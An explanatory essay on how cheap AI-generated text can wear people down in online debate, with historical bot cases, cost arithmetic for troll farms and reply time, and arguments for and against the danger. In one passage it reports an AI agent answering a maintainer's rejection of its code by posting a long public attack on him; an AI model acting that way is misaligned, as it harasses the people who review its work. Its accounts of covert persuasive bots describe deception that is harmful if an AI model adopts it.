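# Cheap machine-written text and the exhaustion of people in online debate

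## What it means to wear people down with text

Attrition in an online dispute means winning by using up the other side's time and willingness to continue, without persuading anyone. People have done this for as long as they have had forums. It has drawn new interest because language models, AI systems that write text on request, can now produce a plausible reply for a fraction of a cent, while a person still needs minutes to answer it. People who moderate and write about online communities disagree about how much this gap matters.

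In 1989, a simple chat program wore someone down. On 2 May that year, a user at Drake University in Iowa sent a chat message to Mark Humphrys, a computer science student in Dublin, who had gone out and left the program running to answer his messages. It was a foul-mouthed version of Eliza, an early chatbot that matches words in the latest message to stock responses, and it kept no record of earlier messages. The user stayed for an hour and a half. He noticed the repetition, complained that he might as well be talking to a robot, and guessed that Humphrys had attached stock phrases to particular keys. He never realized that he was talking to a program, and he left in a rage. Humphrys (2008) wrote in *How my program passed the Turing Test*, "He must quit, because my program never will." The conversation ended at 9.39 p.m. Dublin time, according to Internet Underground's *Invasion of the Internet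 Imposters* (1996), and Humphrys found out the next day.

Some later exchanges lasted longer. In 2016 the writer Sarah Nyberg built Arguetron, a Twitter bot (an account whose posts software writes or sends) that posted a progressive opinion every ten minutes and argued with anyone who addressed it. One opponent kept going for about ten hours "without catching on", according to Engadget's *Sarah Nyberg's Twitter bot feeds the emptiness of alt-right trolls* (2016). Such long exchanges were exceptional. Several of the friends and strangers who reached Humphrys's program without warning backed off after a line or two. Many of Arguetron's conversations, according to Gizmodo's *These Bigots Have No Idea They’re Arguing With a Bot*, looked like people knowingly playing with a machine. Most people can walk away from a program that never stops replying, and those who stay are the ones who feel they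 have to answer.

### Attrition, persuasion and distraction

The user in Iowa lost an afternoon and nothing else. Attrition matters only if the dispute has an audience or an outcome that one side wins because the other stops taking part.

Attrition differs from persuasion and distraction, two other aims that mass posting can serve. Persuasion succeeds if readers change their minds, and distraction succeeds if they end up talking about something else. Attrition can succeed even if every reader thinks the posts are stupid, provided that the people who would have answered them give up. An experiment in which machine-written posts change nobody's opinion is therefore evidence against persuasion but not against attrition.

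Flooding, or posting so much that other speech becomes hard to find or answer, is a method that can serve any of these aims. Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump, gave the best-known description of it as a tactic. In a 2018 remark that the blogger DSHR (2023) reproduces, Bannon called the media the real opposition and said the way to deal with them was to "flood the zone with shit". This sounds like both distraction and attrition, since a newsroom that chases every story has less time for each one.

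Text can wear people down even when it is true. Nigel Leck, an Australian software developer, grew tired of typing the same answers to people who denied climate change, so he wrote a bot called AI_AGW to do it instead. Every five minutes, the bot searched Twitter for several hundred set phrases and sent a rebuttal to whoever had used one (Daily Kos, 2010). MIT's *Technology Review* ran the story under the headline "Chatbot Wears Down Proponents of Anti-Science Nonsense". Some of the arguments went on for days, according to Leck in Gizmodo's *Programmer Develops Twitter Bot to Troll Climate Change*, and many of the people in them did not know they were arguing with a bot.

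In an interview for Electronic Book Review's *Climate Bot Panegyric* (2019), Leck described trying to make it very hard to work out that AI_AGW was a computer. That makes it a covert bot, one that hides the software behind it. Leck also recalled that the British climate sceptic Christopher Monckton had argued with it for "half the night". The bot's replies linked to peer-reviewed research, so it wore its opponents down with mostly sound material. Several people asked for the code to use it for the opposite side, but Leck refused. Twitter eventually suspended the account.

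### Why attention runs out first

Attrition uses up attention, the limited time and effort a person can give to reading, checking and answering. A 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, explains why attention is scarce. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes it at length. Simon compared information to rabbits: a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, because rabbits eat lettuce. Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and most of the burden falls on the recipient. Simon suggested that friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. He reported that the total usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel.

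In an argument, the effort of writing a message is a poor guide to the effort the whole exchange takes, because someone also needs time to read, check and reply to the message. Making messages easier to write doesn't shorten that time unless the person answering also hands the work to a machine. Simon had a test for when that helps. An information system relieves the people around it only if it takes in more than it puts out, or in his phrase "listens and thinks more than it speaks". A language model would pass this test if it condensed fifty comments into a paragraph, but not if it wrote the fifty comments.

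Simon was fairly relaxed about this, remarking in the essay that everyone has met someone who talks too fast to refute, and that everyone finds the hole in the argument the next day. For that reason, Simon's father advised never signing anything in front of a salesman. Delay protects a buyer well, but it works less well in a public thread, where readers may have moved on by the time the rebuttal arrives.

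Two old debating tactics exploit the same limit. The Gish gallop, named after the creationist debater Duane Gish, consists of making many weak claims at once. If a comment contains twelve claims that each take ten seconds to state and five minutes to check, a full answer takes an hour. A partial answer leaves some claims unaddressed, and the person who made them can then say that nobody has refuted them. Sealioning, a term from a 2014 web comic, consists of making endless polite demands for evidence over time, each reasonable on its own. Someone who complies gets another demand, but looks evasive if they refuse, and for the first few turns nobody can tell the tactic from honest curiosity. When people use either tactic, their own time and energy limit how much they can do.

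The Italian software developer Alberto Brandolini wrote the most quoted statement of the imbalance in 2013, after watching an interview with the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi. In the version on the health blog Science-Based Medicine, refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it, or about ten times as much. This is an adage, not a measurement, and the true ratio must vary a great deal, since a wrong date takes seconds to correct and a misread clinical trial may take a day.

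Science-Based Medicine also describes a 2023 study that measured how fast a chatbot can produce misinformation. Bradley Menz and colleagues at Flinders University in Australia got OpenAI's ChatGPT to write about 17,000 words of false health posts in roughly an hour, some with invented references. Two rival chatbots did not produce such posts. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than an hour just to read ChatGPT's posts, without checking any references. The researchers did not time how long it takes to refute the posts, so the tenfold figure remains a rule of thumb.

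### Two floods that stopped a conversation

Automated text was wearing people down before language models existed. From 1993 until April 1994, an account under the name Serdar Argic answered seemingly every post that mentioned Turkey or Armenia on Usenet, a worldwide network of text discussion groups that was popular before social media. The replies combined personal abuse with long essays that denied the Armenian genocide and accused the Armenians of massacring Turks. Internet Underground put the volume at hundreds of replies a day, often copied to ten or more groups. Posts about Thanksgiving turkey drew the same essays, which is largely why readers concluded that a program was scanning for keywords. Nobody proved this, and some contemporaries suspected a small group of people sharing a script. Who was behind the account is still a matter of rumour.

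The effect on the groups is clearer. Armeniapedia's *Serdar Argic* reprints a participant's account, written a few years afterwards, in which people who argued back made matters worse because each of their posts set off another harangue. In soc.history, the main group for general history, other conversation "had all but died out". Participants then founded soc.history.moderated, where a moderator approved every post and could remove both the bot's messages and "the futile responses to it". The account is one person's memory of a famous nuisance, and it gives no counts of posts or departures. Still, it describes almost pure attrition, in which conversation nearly stopped with no sign that the essays had convinced anyone. Moderation also took up the attention of a volunteer, who had to check every post.

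No enemy was behind the second flood. Stack Overflow is a site where programmers answer each other's questions and volunteers weed out the bad answers. In December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, its moderators banned answers written with the chatbot. Their reason, given in a statement that the programmer Willison (2022) quoted, fits Simon's argument. The answers were often wrong but usually looked good, and they took almost no effort to post. Users had posted thousands of them, and finding out that one was bad often required a detailed read by someone who knew the subject. This had "effectively swamped our volunteer-based quality curation infrastructure".

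Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes a clause in the ban under which users who kept posting such material would face sanctions "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable". The moderators could no longer keep up with judging each answer on its merits, so they based the rule on where the text came from. Somebody then has to recognise a machine's answer on sight, which is also difficult.

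### What language models and agents changed

The early bots' replies showed that they weren't following the conversation. Serdar Argic answered stuffing recipes with unrelated essays, and Humphrys's program forgot each message after replying to it. In *You've Been Arguing With an Internet Bot*, Fowler (2026) says of the accounts that followed Argic, "The ones that came after learned to read." A language model takes the whole thread as its input, so its reply can address the other person's latest point and stay consistent with what it wrote ten turns earlier. Humphrys's program needed profanity and luck to keep one stranger typing for an hour and a half, whereas a language model can sustain a long exchange by giving relevant replies.

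Machine-written text also varies in wording, so checking it against a list of known spam is not much use. How We Get To Next's *Talking With Bots* explains that early Usenet spam came in identical or nearly identical copies, so programs called cancelbots could compare each message with such a list and delete the matches.

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a series of actions, such as reading a thread and posting replies, without a person approving each one. WTOP's *Are you ready for AI to defame you online* (2026) describes what happened to Scott Shambaugh, a Denver engineer who helps decide which contributions go into a piece of graph-drawing software for scientists. The project accepts only code written by humans, and Shambaugh rejected a submission from an agent, which is routine work for a maintainer. By the next morning, WTOP reports, the agent had replied with a link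 to its own blog, where it had posted a thousand-word attack on the decision and on Shambaugh. Shambaugh could not say what would happen when millions of bots do the same.

Most of the machine text people now deal with probably isn't an attack on anybody, and some of it is commercial. The blogger aphyr, who has moderated online spaces since about 2004, describes comments that praise a detail in a photograph, invent a fond memory about it, and then recommend a video game. Before 2023, a spammer would have paid someone a few cents to write each one. Aphyr now has to tell an "awkward but sincere human" from an automated advertisement, and reports reading more spam and spending longer on each message. Willison (2026) complains of Twitter bots that reply to posts with bland remarks and end with a question, so that the author feels obliged to respond. Vendors sell the software as "reply guy tools".

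Some of this exhaustion comes from carelessness among colleagues. In *AI and Brandolini's Hell Loop*, the software engineer Calcado recalls an old way of dealing with people who offered strong opinions on a project they had not studied, which was to ask them to show their work. Most dropped the matter, and a few went away and learned something. Now such a person can have a model write a long, plausible case. The engineer reads it closely and lists the errors, and the colleague pastes the list back into the model and tells it to defend the original point. Each round takes the engineer an afternoon and the colleague a minute. Calcado advises people to stop engaging, which is also what someone deliberately trying to wear them down would want.

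Readers lose the time whatever the writer intended, but intent matters for blame, for the law and for the choice of remedy. A rule or a quiet word may stop a colleague, and a spammer will quit when the money runs out, but an opponent with a cause may not stop for either reason.

Opinion on how much this matters divides broadly into three views. The first is that cheap text lets whichever side is willing to use it exhaust the side that is not. The second is that the danger is overstated. The blog Astral Codex Ten, writing about disinformation, doubts that a hundred more tailored arguments add much once ten people are already making them, though it treats a broader warning about chatbot propaganda, from the blogger Philosophy Bear, as a more sophisticated worry. This doubt concerns persuasion, and people disagree about whether it also applies to attrition. The third view is that the volume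 of text does less harm than the suspicion it causes, as people begin to treat one another as possible machines. Supporters of these views disagree on questions that evidence can address: whether people or software can recognise machine text, what troll farms (organisations that pay people to post under false identities) and state campaigns have achieved, whether floods of text drive people out of debates, and whether platforms and laws can make flooding expensive again.

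## The view that cheap text lets one side exhaust the other

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, set out the core of this view in 2017, before any language model could sustain an argument. His essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia, applies Simon's point about attention to censorship. Modern American free-speech law grew from opinions that a few judges wrote around the 1920s. It assumed that few people would go to the trouble of speaking in public and that listeners had plenty of time for those who did, so a government that wanted to stop an argument had to target the speaker. Wu thinks neither assumption still holds. Almost anyone can now publish, and listeners have far more than they can read, so a censor can leave the speaker alone and use up the listeners' attention instead.

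Language models matter to this argument because they make text cheap to produce. Much of the case for the view therefore rests on comparing what it takes to send a reply with what it takes to answer one.

### Flooding as censorship

Wu describes "troll armies", crowds of abusive posters who try to wear a speaker down until another critical article no longer seems worth the trouble. Wu writes that the Russian government pioneered them as a system in the early 2000s, using loyal volunteers, commentators paid by the piece and full-time staff. The American writer Lindy West faced a crowd with no known government behind it. Each controversial column brought in abuse faster than West could keep up with. West took the message to be "we'll stop when you're gone", and eventually left Twitter and other social media. This was attrition rather than persuasion, since people who send rape threats don't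 expect to change the recipient's mind.

Flooding targets the audience. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, in an essay that Longreads (2018) excerpted, counts both harassment and flooding among the most effective forms of censorship today. Harassment campaigns put a "disproportionate cost on the act of speaking out", while bots that troll and distract swamp the attention of the press. Neither usually breaks a law. Governments also have a practical reason to prefer these methods, because arresting an obscure critic gives the critic an audience. Rebecca Tushnet, another law professor, wrote in a reply to Wu for the Knight First Amendment Institute that pamphleteers are now "buried in the crowd, not arrested".

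Wu concludes that flooding "can be just as effective as more traditional forms of censorship". Wu bases this judgement on cases, without measuring the effect of any flood, and the largest case fits attrition poorly. It comes from research by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year. Most of those comments celebrate the country or the Party. The commenters avoid arguing with sceptics, and the researchers suggest this is because letting an argument die usually works better than starting one and angering people. This flood is therefore a form of distraction that avoids the long exchanges that wear an opponent down.

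A campaign in Turkey is a closer example. Tufekci, whom Wu quotes, says it challenged the credibility of government critics with everything from reasonable questions to plainly false accusations. In Tufekci's account, the aim was to overwhelm people with bad and disturbing information until they gave up trying to work out what was true. This tires readers before it tires the critics, who lose their audience even if they keep going.

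Philosophy Bear, a pseudonymous left-wing blogger, applied the worry to language models and framed it as a matter of class. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten, Bear argues that because the chips that run language models are expensive, the wealthy will be able to command "vast armies of bots", and what democracy the internet has will erode. Bear adds that charging people to post might keep the bots out, but would also make the internet less democratic. Bear advises people to log off and start building organisations in person.

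Alexander doubts most of this and warns that his version of the argument may not match Bear's, but he describes how it might feel to be the target. A friendly stranger turns up in someone's replies or private messages, answers every objection, and keeps probing the points on which that person is least sure. Alexander is concerned with persuasion, but a machine also never needs to sleep or go to work, so the person can spend a whole evening replying without being persuaded of anything.

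This view gives a reason to reconsider Bear's advice. If people who care about a dispute log off because bots have made arguing pointless, the owner of the bots has won the dispute, whether or not those people then organise somewhere better.

### Groups of agents that do not tire

The most developed version of the view is in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science* by 22 researchers in computer science, psychology, politics and neighbouring fields. It defines a swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying their tone and content, adapt to the responses they get, need little human oversight, and can work on several platforms at once. One operator could run thousands of such personas.

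Much of the article concerns persuasion, especially through the false impression that everybody already agrees. It also describes constant presence as an advantage in its own right, saying that "AI's relentless operational endurance becomes a weapon against limited human efforts". Human-run campaigns come and go because staff need wages and rest, whereas agents can stay in a community for as long as someone pays for the computing.

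Several of the harms they list don't depend on changing any reader's opinion. Of these, harassment is the closest to attrition. A swarm could send tailored abuse to a politician, journalist, academic or whistleblower from thousands of accounts that look unconnected, and adjust it as the target reacts. Monitoring teams would need time to work out whether the abuse was a campaign or real public anger. By then the target may have left public life, and exposing the swarm would not bring them back, so timing matters here as much as volume.

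Saturation does not target individuals. If machine-written spam fills a feed, people have to search harder for human conversation, and some will stop searching. Others may rely on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame to decide whom to trust. Schroeder and colleagues fear that celebrities and officials would then get most of the attention and ordinary participants would be noticed less.

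They also expect distrust to push people into private groups and silence, a harm that would come more from suspicion than from the text itself. A last route may matter a great deal, but it doesn't exhaust people because it bypasses human attention. Networks of pro-Kremlin websites appear to publish for the programs that collect training data, in the hope that future language models will repeat their claims.

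Schroeder and colleagues call these routes "conditional claims that may materialize", and they cite no documented case of a swarm driving a person out of public life. They also name some opposing forces. People may move to smaller communities or rely more on outlets they can hold to account. Platforms depend on engagement, so they have a commercial reason to act before many users leave, but Schroeder and colleagues expect them to keep manipulation at a tolerable level rather than eliminate it.

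The article gives two reasons why the other side could not even things up by running cheap agents of its own. Posts that provoke outrage and fear tend to travel further than careful ones, and people with scruples won't use impersonation and deceit, which account for much of the agents' effect. The same team adds elsewhere that defensive agents which post indiscriminately would bury human voices as thoroughly as the attackers do. These arguments lead to the view's claim that the side willing to use such methods wins. That side need not have a bad cause, though, since Leck's covert climate bot argued for the scientific consensus.

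### What a post costs to make

Micah Musser, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, worked out how much money a language model would save a propagandist. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, first calculates the cost of posts written by people. If a worker earns *w* dollars an hour and writes *L* posts an hour, each post costs *w/L*. Troll farms don't publish accounts, so Musser pieced together the two numbers from press reports about Russian operations, mainly the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in St Petersburg, and Cyber Front Z, a later outfit that seems to have links to it.

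| Evidence | Pay per hour | Posts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency job advertisements, 2014–15 | $2.86–9.53 | not stated |
| Reports on the Internet Research Agency, 2014 | $3.62–5.44 (from its budget) | 5–6.25 tweets |
| Cyber Front Z, 2022 | $1.41–2.78 | 20–25 comments |

A post costs 6 cents at the lowest wage and highest output, and $1.91 at the highest wage and lowest output. Musser drew thousands of random combinations between these extremes, and the average was 44 cents. This happens to be close to the 50 cents a post implied by the popular name for China's paid commentators, the "50 cent army", although King and colleagues doubt that most of them are paid by the post.

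The only cost of each machine-written post is computing. Providers charge by the token, a chunk of text somewhat shorter than a word on average, and Musser assumed 40 tokens for a tweet or short comment. At 2023 prices, a post that long cost $0.0006 to $0.0024 with a commercial model. Musser allowed up to $0.024 for an operator who ran a model on their own machines. A fully automatic campaign is therefore always cheaper per post than a human one, and with enough posts the savings exceed any initial outlay. If each post saved about 43 cents, an operator who spent $600 adapting a free model would recover the money after about 1,400 posts.

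Musser thought most propagandists would want someone to check the drafts, which changes the sum. Suppose that a person can review drafts *α* times as fast as they could write posts, that a fraction *p* of the drafts is usable, and that the computing for each draft costs *IC*. Reviewing one draft costs *w/(αL)* in wages. Since only a fraction *p* survives, the operator pays for 1/*p* drafts to get one post. The reviewer beats the writer when

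(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) × 1/*p* < *w/L*

Computing costs are small next to wages, so using a model saves money roughly when *α* > 1/*p*, where *α* is how many times faster a person reviews drafts than writes them and *p* is the share of drafts that are usable. If one draft in four is usable, the person has to review more than four times as fast as they write. Musser had no data on troll-farm workers reviewing drafts, so he borrowed a range for *α* of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers who use AI suggestions. Over that range, a model starts to save money on average when about 25% of its drafts are usable, with a 95% interval of 12% to 51%. A very reliable model cuts the cost of content by up to 70%. For ten million posts with 75% of drafts usable, the expected saving is about $3 million, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

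States have published posts on the scale of ten million. Musser estimates from datasets that Twitter released for parts of 2018 to 2021 that accounts linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey each exceeded that number.

Companies that sell access to a model can watch for propagandists and block them. Musser estimates that a company would have to catch about 4% of all outputs to deter a propagandist completely, assuming the alternative was to go back to human writers. But the propagandist can also download a free model, which nobody can monitor. If a free model produced usable drafts 70% of the time, compared with 75% for the commercial one, monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

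Musser's 40-token post, which cost $0.0024 to write with GPT-4 in 2023, would now cost $0.00002 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a 120-fold drop. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reported in September that Luna, a small model for routine work, costs 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. Much of that drop is very recent. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists Luna's predecessor at $6 per million output tokens in June and $1.20 by the end of July.

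A reply in an argument takes more text than a tweet, because the software has to read the thread and the reply has to be long enough to make a case. Reading 2,000 tokens of thread and writing a 300-token reply with GPT-6 Luna costs about $0.00035, so a dollar buys more than 2,800 replies. Any reasoning text the model generates before it answers would add to that. The same reply from OpenAI's larger GPT-6 Sol would cost 0.7 cents. Even a teenager could afford these prices, so Bear's expectation that the price of computing would reserve bot armies for the wealthy looks wrong, at least for text.

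Falling computing prices save almost nothing for a campaign that keeps its human reviewer. At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a post written by a person costs about 36 cents. If 75% of machine drafts are usable, a reviewed post cost about 9 cents at 2023 computing prices and would cost about 8 cents if computing were free, because nearly all of the cost is the reviewer's pay. The sender spends vastly less than the recipient only when nobody reviews the drafts.

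Musser notes in a footnote that full automation "may be a perfectly workable strategy", even with the models of 2023, if the goal is distraction and the quality of individual posts doesn't matter. Attrition is a little more demanding, because a reply has to seem worth answering, and people can dismiss gibberish in a second. But a reply can be wrong, repetitive or beside the point and still take up someone's time, so a sender who wants only that has little reason to pay a reviewer. In 2023, Twitter users were already finding accounts that had posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, which suggests that nobody was checking the output.

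Musser acknowledges that writing is only one of a campaign's expenses, and that maintaining a large stock of fake accounts often costs more. Propagandists also do not always choose the cheapest option. Analysts expected a wave of Russian deepfakes in the 2010s, but for years it mostly failed to arrive. A government department whose standing depends on how many people it employs may not want to replace them with machines. So nearly free text does not make a campaign nearly free, largely because the accounts still cost money.

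### What a reply costs to answer

Musser's model leaves out the recipient. A similar calculation for that person needs four numbers, and the values below are invented for illustration. Suppose someone has *T* minutes for a dispute, takes *s* minutes to skim a reply and another *r* minutes to answer one, and answers a share *q* of the replies that arrive. Each incoming reply then takes *s + qr* minutes on average, so the person runs out of time after *T/(s + qr)* replies.

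The table is for a person with an hour to spend, who takes 15 seconds to skim a reply and 12 minutes to answer one. The last two columns give the cost of sending enough replies to fill that hour, using either GPT-6 Luna at $0.00035 per reply or a human writer at Musser's average of $0.44.

| Share answered | Minutes used per reply | Replies that fill the hour | Cost with a model | Cost with people |
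|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 6.25 | about 10 | under half a cent | about $4 |
| One in ten | 1.45 | about 41 | 1.4 cents | $18 |
| None | 0.25 | 240 | 8.4 cents | $106 |

Most of the drain comes from answering messages. Someone who answers half of the messages they get spends only 4% of the hour skimming, so learning to skim twice as fast would hardly help. Cutting the time for each answer from 12 minutes to 6 would let them get through about 18 messages an hour instead of 10. If they answered none, they could skim 240. Their habit of responding therefore matters more than the number of messages they receive.

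Troll farms could already exhaust one person. A worker at Cyber Front Z was paid under $3 an hour and wrote 20 to 25 comments in that time, more than twice as many as it takes to fill the hour of someone who answers half of them. Even a bored person could always wear out a determined arguer. Cheap text has changed how many people one sender can exhaust at once, and whether they are worth targeting. A government might pay $3 an hour to go after a well-known journalist, but when the same work costs a cent or less, a crank can go after everyone who spoke at a planning meeting, provided that the accounts aren't shut down.

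The defender may need more than 12 minutes. According to an opinion piece on ArcaMax, researchers from Oxford and the London School of Economics tested 19 language models on nearly 80,000 people. When told to persuade by focusing on facts and information, models such as GPT-4o made around 25 claims in a ten-minute conversation. Checking them all would take about two hours at five minutes each. This instruction also made the models less accurate, so a fair number of the claims would need checking. The study measured persuasion and did not time rebuttals, but it shows that a model can produce a Gish gallop on request.

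The formula underestimates the effect of abuse because it counts only minutes, and attrition also uses up people's willingness to continue. Just reading the messages was enough to wear Lindy West down. Reading 240 threats and insults at 15 seconds each takes an hour, and many people would give up long before the end. The formula also overestimates the defender's work, because it treats every reply as new. Fifty replies that make the same point need only one answer and a link to it, though a swarm that varied its arguments as well as its wording would remove that saving.

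People also differ in how freely they can choose *q*. A private person can mute a thread, but the volunteers at Stack Overflow couldn't ignore answers, because their job was to judge each one and an unchecked answer might mislead the next programmer. Public bodies that ask for comments are in a similar position, because they can't then ignore what the public sends. In spring 2017, as Wu recounts, someone used software to file comments with the US Federal Communications Commission in the names of over 100,000 people, all apparently against its net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic. The view is most convincing for people in these positions, and much weaker for those who argue online as a hobby.

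A defender could also use a model to write answers. If checking and posting each draft took one minute instead of 12, the person who answers half of the replies would last for 80 replies. That helps only if one minute is enough to catch the draft's mistakes. It also adds 40 machine-drafted answers to the 80 replies in the thread, and everyone else then has to scroll past them all.

### The people reading along

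Onlookers in a public dispute may think a claim went unanswered because nobody could answer it, so ignoring the replies doesn't settle the matter the way it would if only two parties were involved. With each new reply, the defender has to choose again between saving time and contesting the point in front of the audience.

Experiments suggest the worry about onlookers is justified. Leticia Bode and Emily Vraga (2018), in *See Something, Say Something*, showed people a simulated Facebook feed that contained misinformation about the Zika virus. Some also saw corrective stories, either from an algorithm or from other users. Both kinds were about equally effective at reducing false beliefs among people who only read the feed. Onlookers therefore lose something when ordinary users don't post corrections.

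Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch (2019) tested the effect of silence more directly in *Effective Strategies for Rebutting Science Denialism in Public Discussions*. They ran six experiments on how audiences react to someone who denies a scientific finding, and the effect was worst when no one answered the denier. Supplying the facts helped, and so did pointing out the denier's rhetorical trick, such as demanding impossible certainty about a vaccine, but doing both helped no more than doing one.

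That last result is good news for a tired defender, because deniers use the same few tricks on every subject. A person can learn to name the tricks instead of researching each claim. If an answer that names the trick took two minutes, someone who answered half of all replies would get through 48 replies in an hour instead of 10. They could also answer only the first few and ignore the rest, since onlookers probably don't read to the bottom.

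In a flooded thread, though, a correction soon gets replies, and the replies beneath a text can change how people take it. In *The "Nasty Effect"* (2014), Ashley Anderson, Dominique Brossard and colleagues had Americans read a blog post about nanotechnology followed by either civil or rude comments. The rude comments widened the differences in perceived risk between more and less religious readers, and between those who already supported the technology and those who didn't. This evidence is indirect, since the post was not a correction and the comments were not machine-written, but it suggests that replies can weaken the effect of a careful text without refuting anything in it.

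Neither the Zika experiment nor the work on science denial tested what happens when many further objections follow a correction, as they would with a swarm. One good reply may hold up against fifty bad ones if onlookers mostly remember that somebody gave a sensible answer. But if they go by who spoke last, the side that never has to stop has the advantage, and at current prices another round costs it a small fraction of a cent.

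## The view that the danger is overstated

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that it will lead to much harm. Propagandists could already write more than anyone would read, so lowering the cost of text further won't help them much. The people they target can also use the same software to reply.

### Supply, demand and reach

Scott Alexander argued in 2023, in the essay that quotes Philosophy Bear, that text was never scarce. His example was Alex Berenson, who has written skillfully against COVID vaccines for years. Most people have read at most one or two of Berenson's pieces. Alexander argued that how much of this material people see depends on what the media cover and what people choose to look at. A million machines writing like Berenson would change neither, since he already writes more than most people will ever read.

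Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) made a similar case in *Misinformation reloaded?*, using research on media use. A larger supply of misinformation leads people to consume more of it only if they want more than they can already find, and the researchers saw no sign of that. Misinformation is free and plentiful, while good journalism is often paywalled, yet the average internet user consumes very little misinformation. A small, very active group consumes most of it. Its members have no special access, but they tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans. Better-written misinformation would not change much either, because misinformation is so rare beside reliable content that AI would have to increase its appeal by 20 to 100 times as much as it increased that of reliable content to tip the balance. Most of this evidence comes from wealthy democracies, and Simon and colleagues do not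 rule out larger effects elsewhere.

This view has the same premise Wu took from Herbert Simon, that attention is finite, but the opposite conclusion, that most of the extra text will go unread. That seems right for articles and videos, which have to compete for an audience, but less so for a reply addressed to one person, because the platform delivers it to them, often with a notification.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, tested the sceptical view against the 2024 elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's worldwide collection of AI use in that year's campaigns. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a clone of his own voice to read typed messages to voters. For each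 of the other 39, they estimated that making similar content without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, in which crude conventional fakes appeared seven times as often as AI content in misinformation about the American election. Their explanation is that successful misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it, and those people don't need it to be polished.

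A few hundred dollars is trivial for a video that a campaign hopes a million people will watch, but far too much for a reply meant to occupy one person for ten minutes, so a fall in the cost per item ought to matter most for attrition. A collection of notable fakes is also a poor place to look for attrition, since no journalist would log ten thousand tiresome replies one by one. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the collection may have many gaps. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* argued that the early predictions of catastrophe rested on very little evidence, but that there is also too little data to declare that AI made no difference in 2024.

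### What stands between a bot and its target

Alexander is also calm about bots that approach people directly, because people already filter strangers. As a well-known blogger, he hears from many people who fake shallow friendships to win his support for something, and he ignores almost all of them. He talks to people he knows, people his community vouches for, and people who have said something original before. Some famous users accept replies only from accounts they follow. Less famous people have sorted themselves into communities that work like villages, with jargon and standards that Alexander expected off-the-shelf chatbots to get wrong. The jargon presumably offers less protection now that an agent can read a community's archive before it posts.

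Alexander admits a gap in this argument. Some people do answer random bad-faith objections in their Twitter replies, and he concedes that chatbots might cause mischief there. Attrition depends on these people, who in the time formula answer a large share of what they receive. Simon and colleagues leave the same gap. In a footnote, they mention bots that message and befriend people, but they call the possibility entirely speculative and do not discuss it.

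Filtering also works only for people who are free to ignore messages, and moderators and officials often aren't. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026), Gilbert, who helps moderate Reddit's AskHistorians forum, describes keeping a community human as a new and gruelling job for volunteers. Filters can also make people miss conversations they would have enjoyed. Alexander once nearly blocked a stranger who messaged him on Facebook because her profile looked like spam, but she mentioned his blog just in time and they had a good conversation. He expects to block more people like her if chatbots improve.

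Where social filters fail, Alexander expects technical ones to take over. Sites could use puzzles that are hard for software, or ask a large company to confirm that an account has years of normal-looking messages. As a last resort, they could charge for accounts. A propagandist could pay for one account but not for thousands, and one account that messaged thousands of people would be easy to spot. Alexander's argument doesn't depend on these measures working perfectly. If bots ever made social media bad enough that people ought to log off, as Philosophy Bear advises, the companies would have strong reason to impose strict checks, and users would put up with them. Alexander worries more that governments and corporations will use bots as an excuse to take away people's privacy.

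That argument is reasonable for a crisis that everyone can see. It is weaker if the damage is individual people giving up on particular subjects, because a platform may not notice them leave or have much reason to care.

Alexander also thinks fear of a backlash will hold propagandists back. If he found out that a friend he had talked to daily for a year was a chatbot working for Pepsi, he would never buy another can. He thinks political causes run a smaller risk, since a communist bot is no evidence against communism, but that few people would be calm enough to see it that way. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) lends his view some support. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators keep their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit legal and reputational damage. It contrasts this finding with the view that cost and distribution hold deepfakes back, and so disputes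 part of Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation.

A backlash requires a victim who feels betrayed and a known sponsor to blame. A covert bot meant only to tire someone out doesn't need to befriend them, and if its owner stays anonymous, people have nobody to boycott.

Alexander also points out that articles about chatbot propaganda usually imagine someone spreading disinformation about COVID, which governments, social media companies and AI companies all oppose. He suggests that the side with ten times as many people and a hundred times the support will win the race to use the technology. The main danger would then be that bots lock in established opinion and drown out dissent, especially in China, with its paid commentators. A commenter sent him a study of climate bots on Twitter in which 83.1% of the bots' tweets supported activism and 16.9% supported scepticism. This argument changes who is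 at risk but doesn't make the danger smaller, because the majority's bots can still wear dissidents out until they stop arguing.

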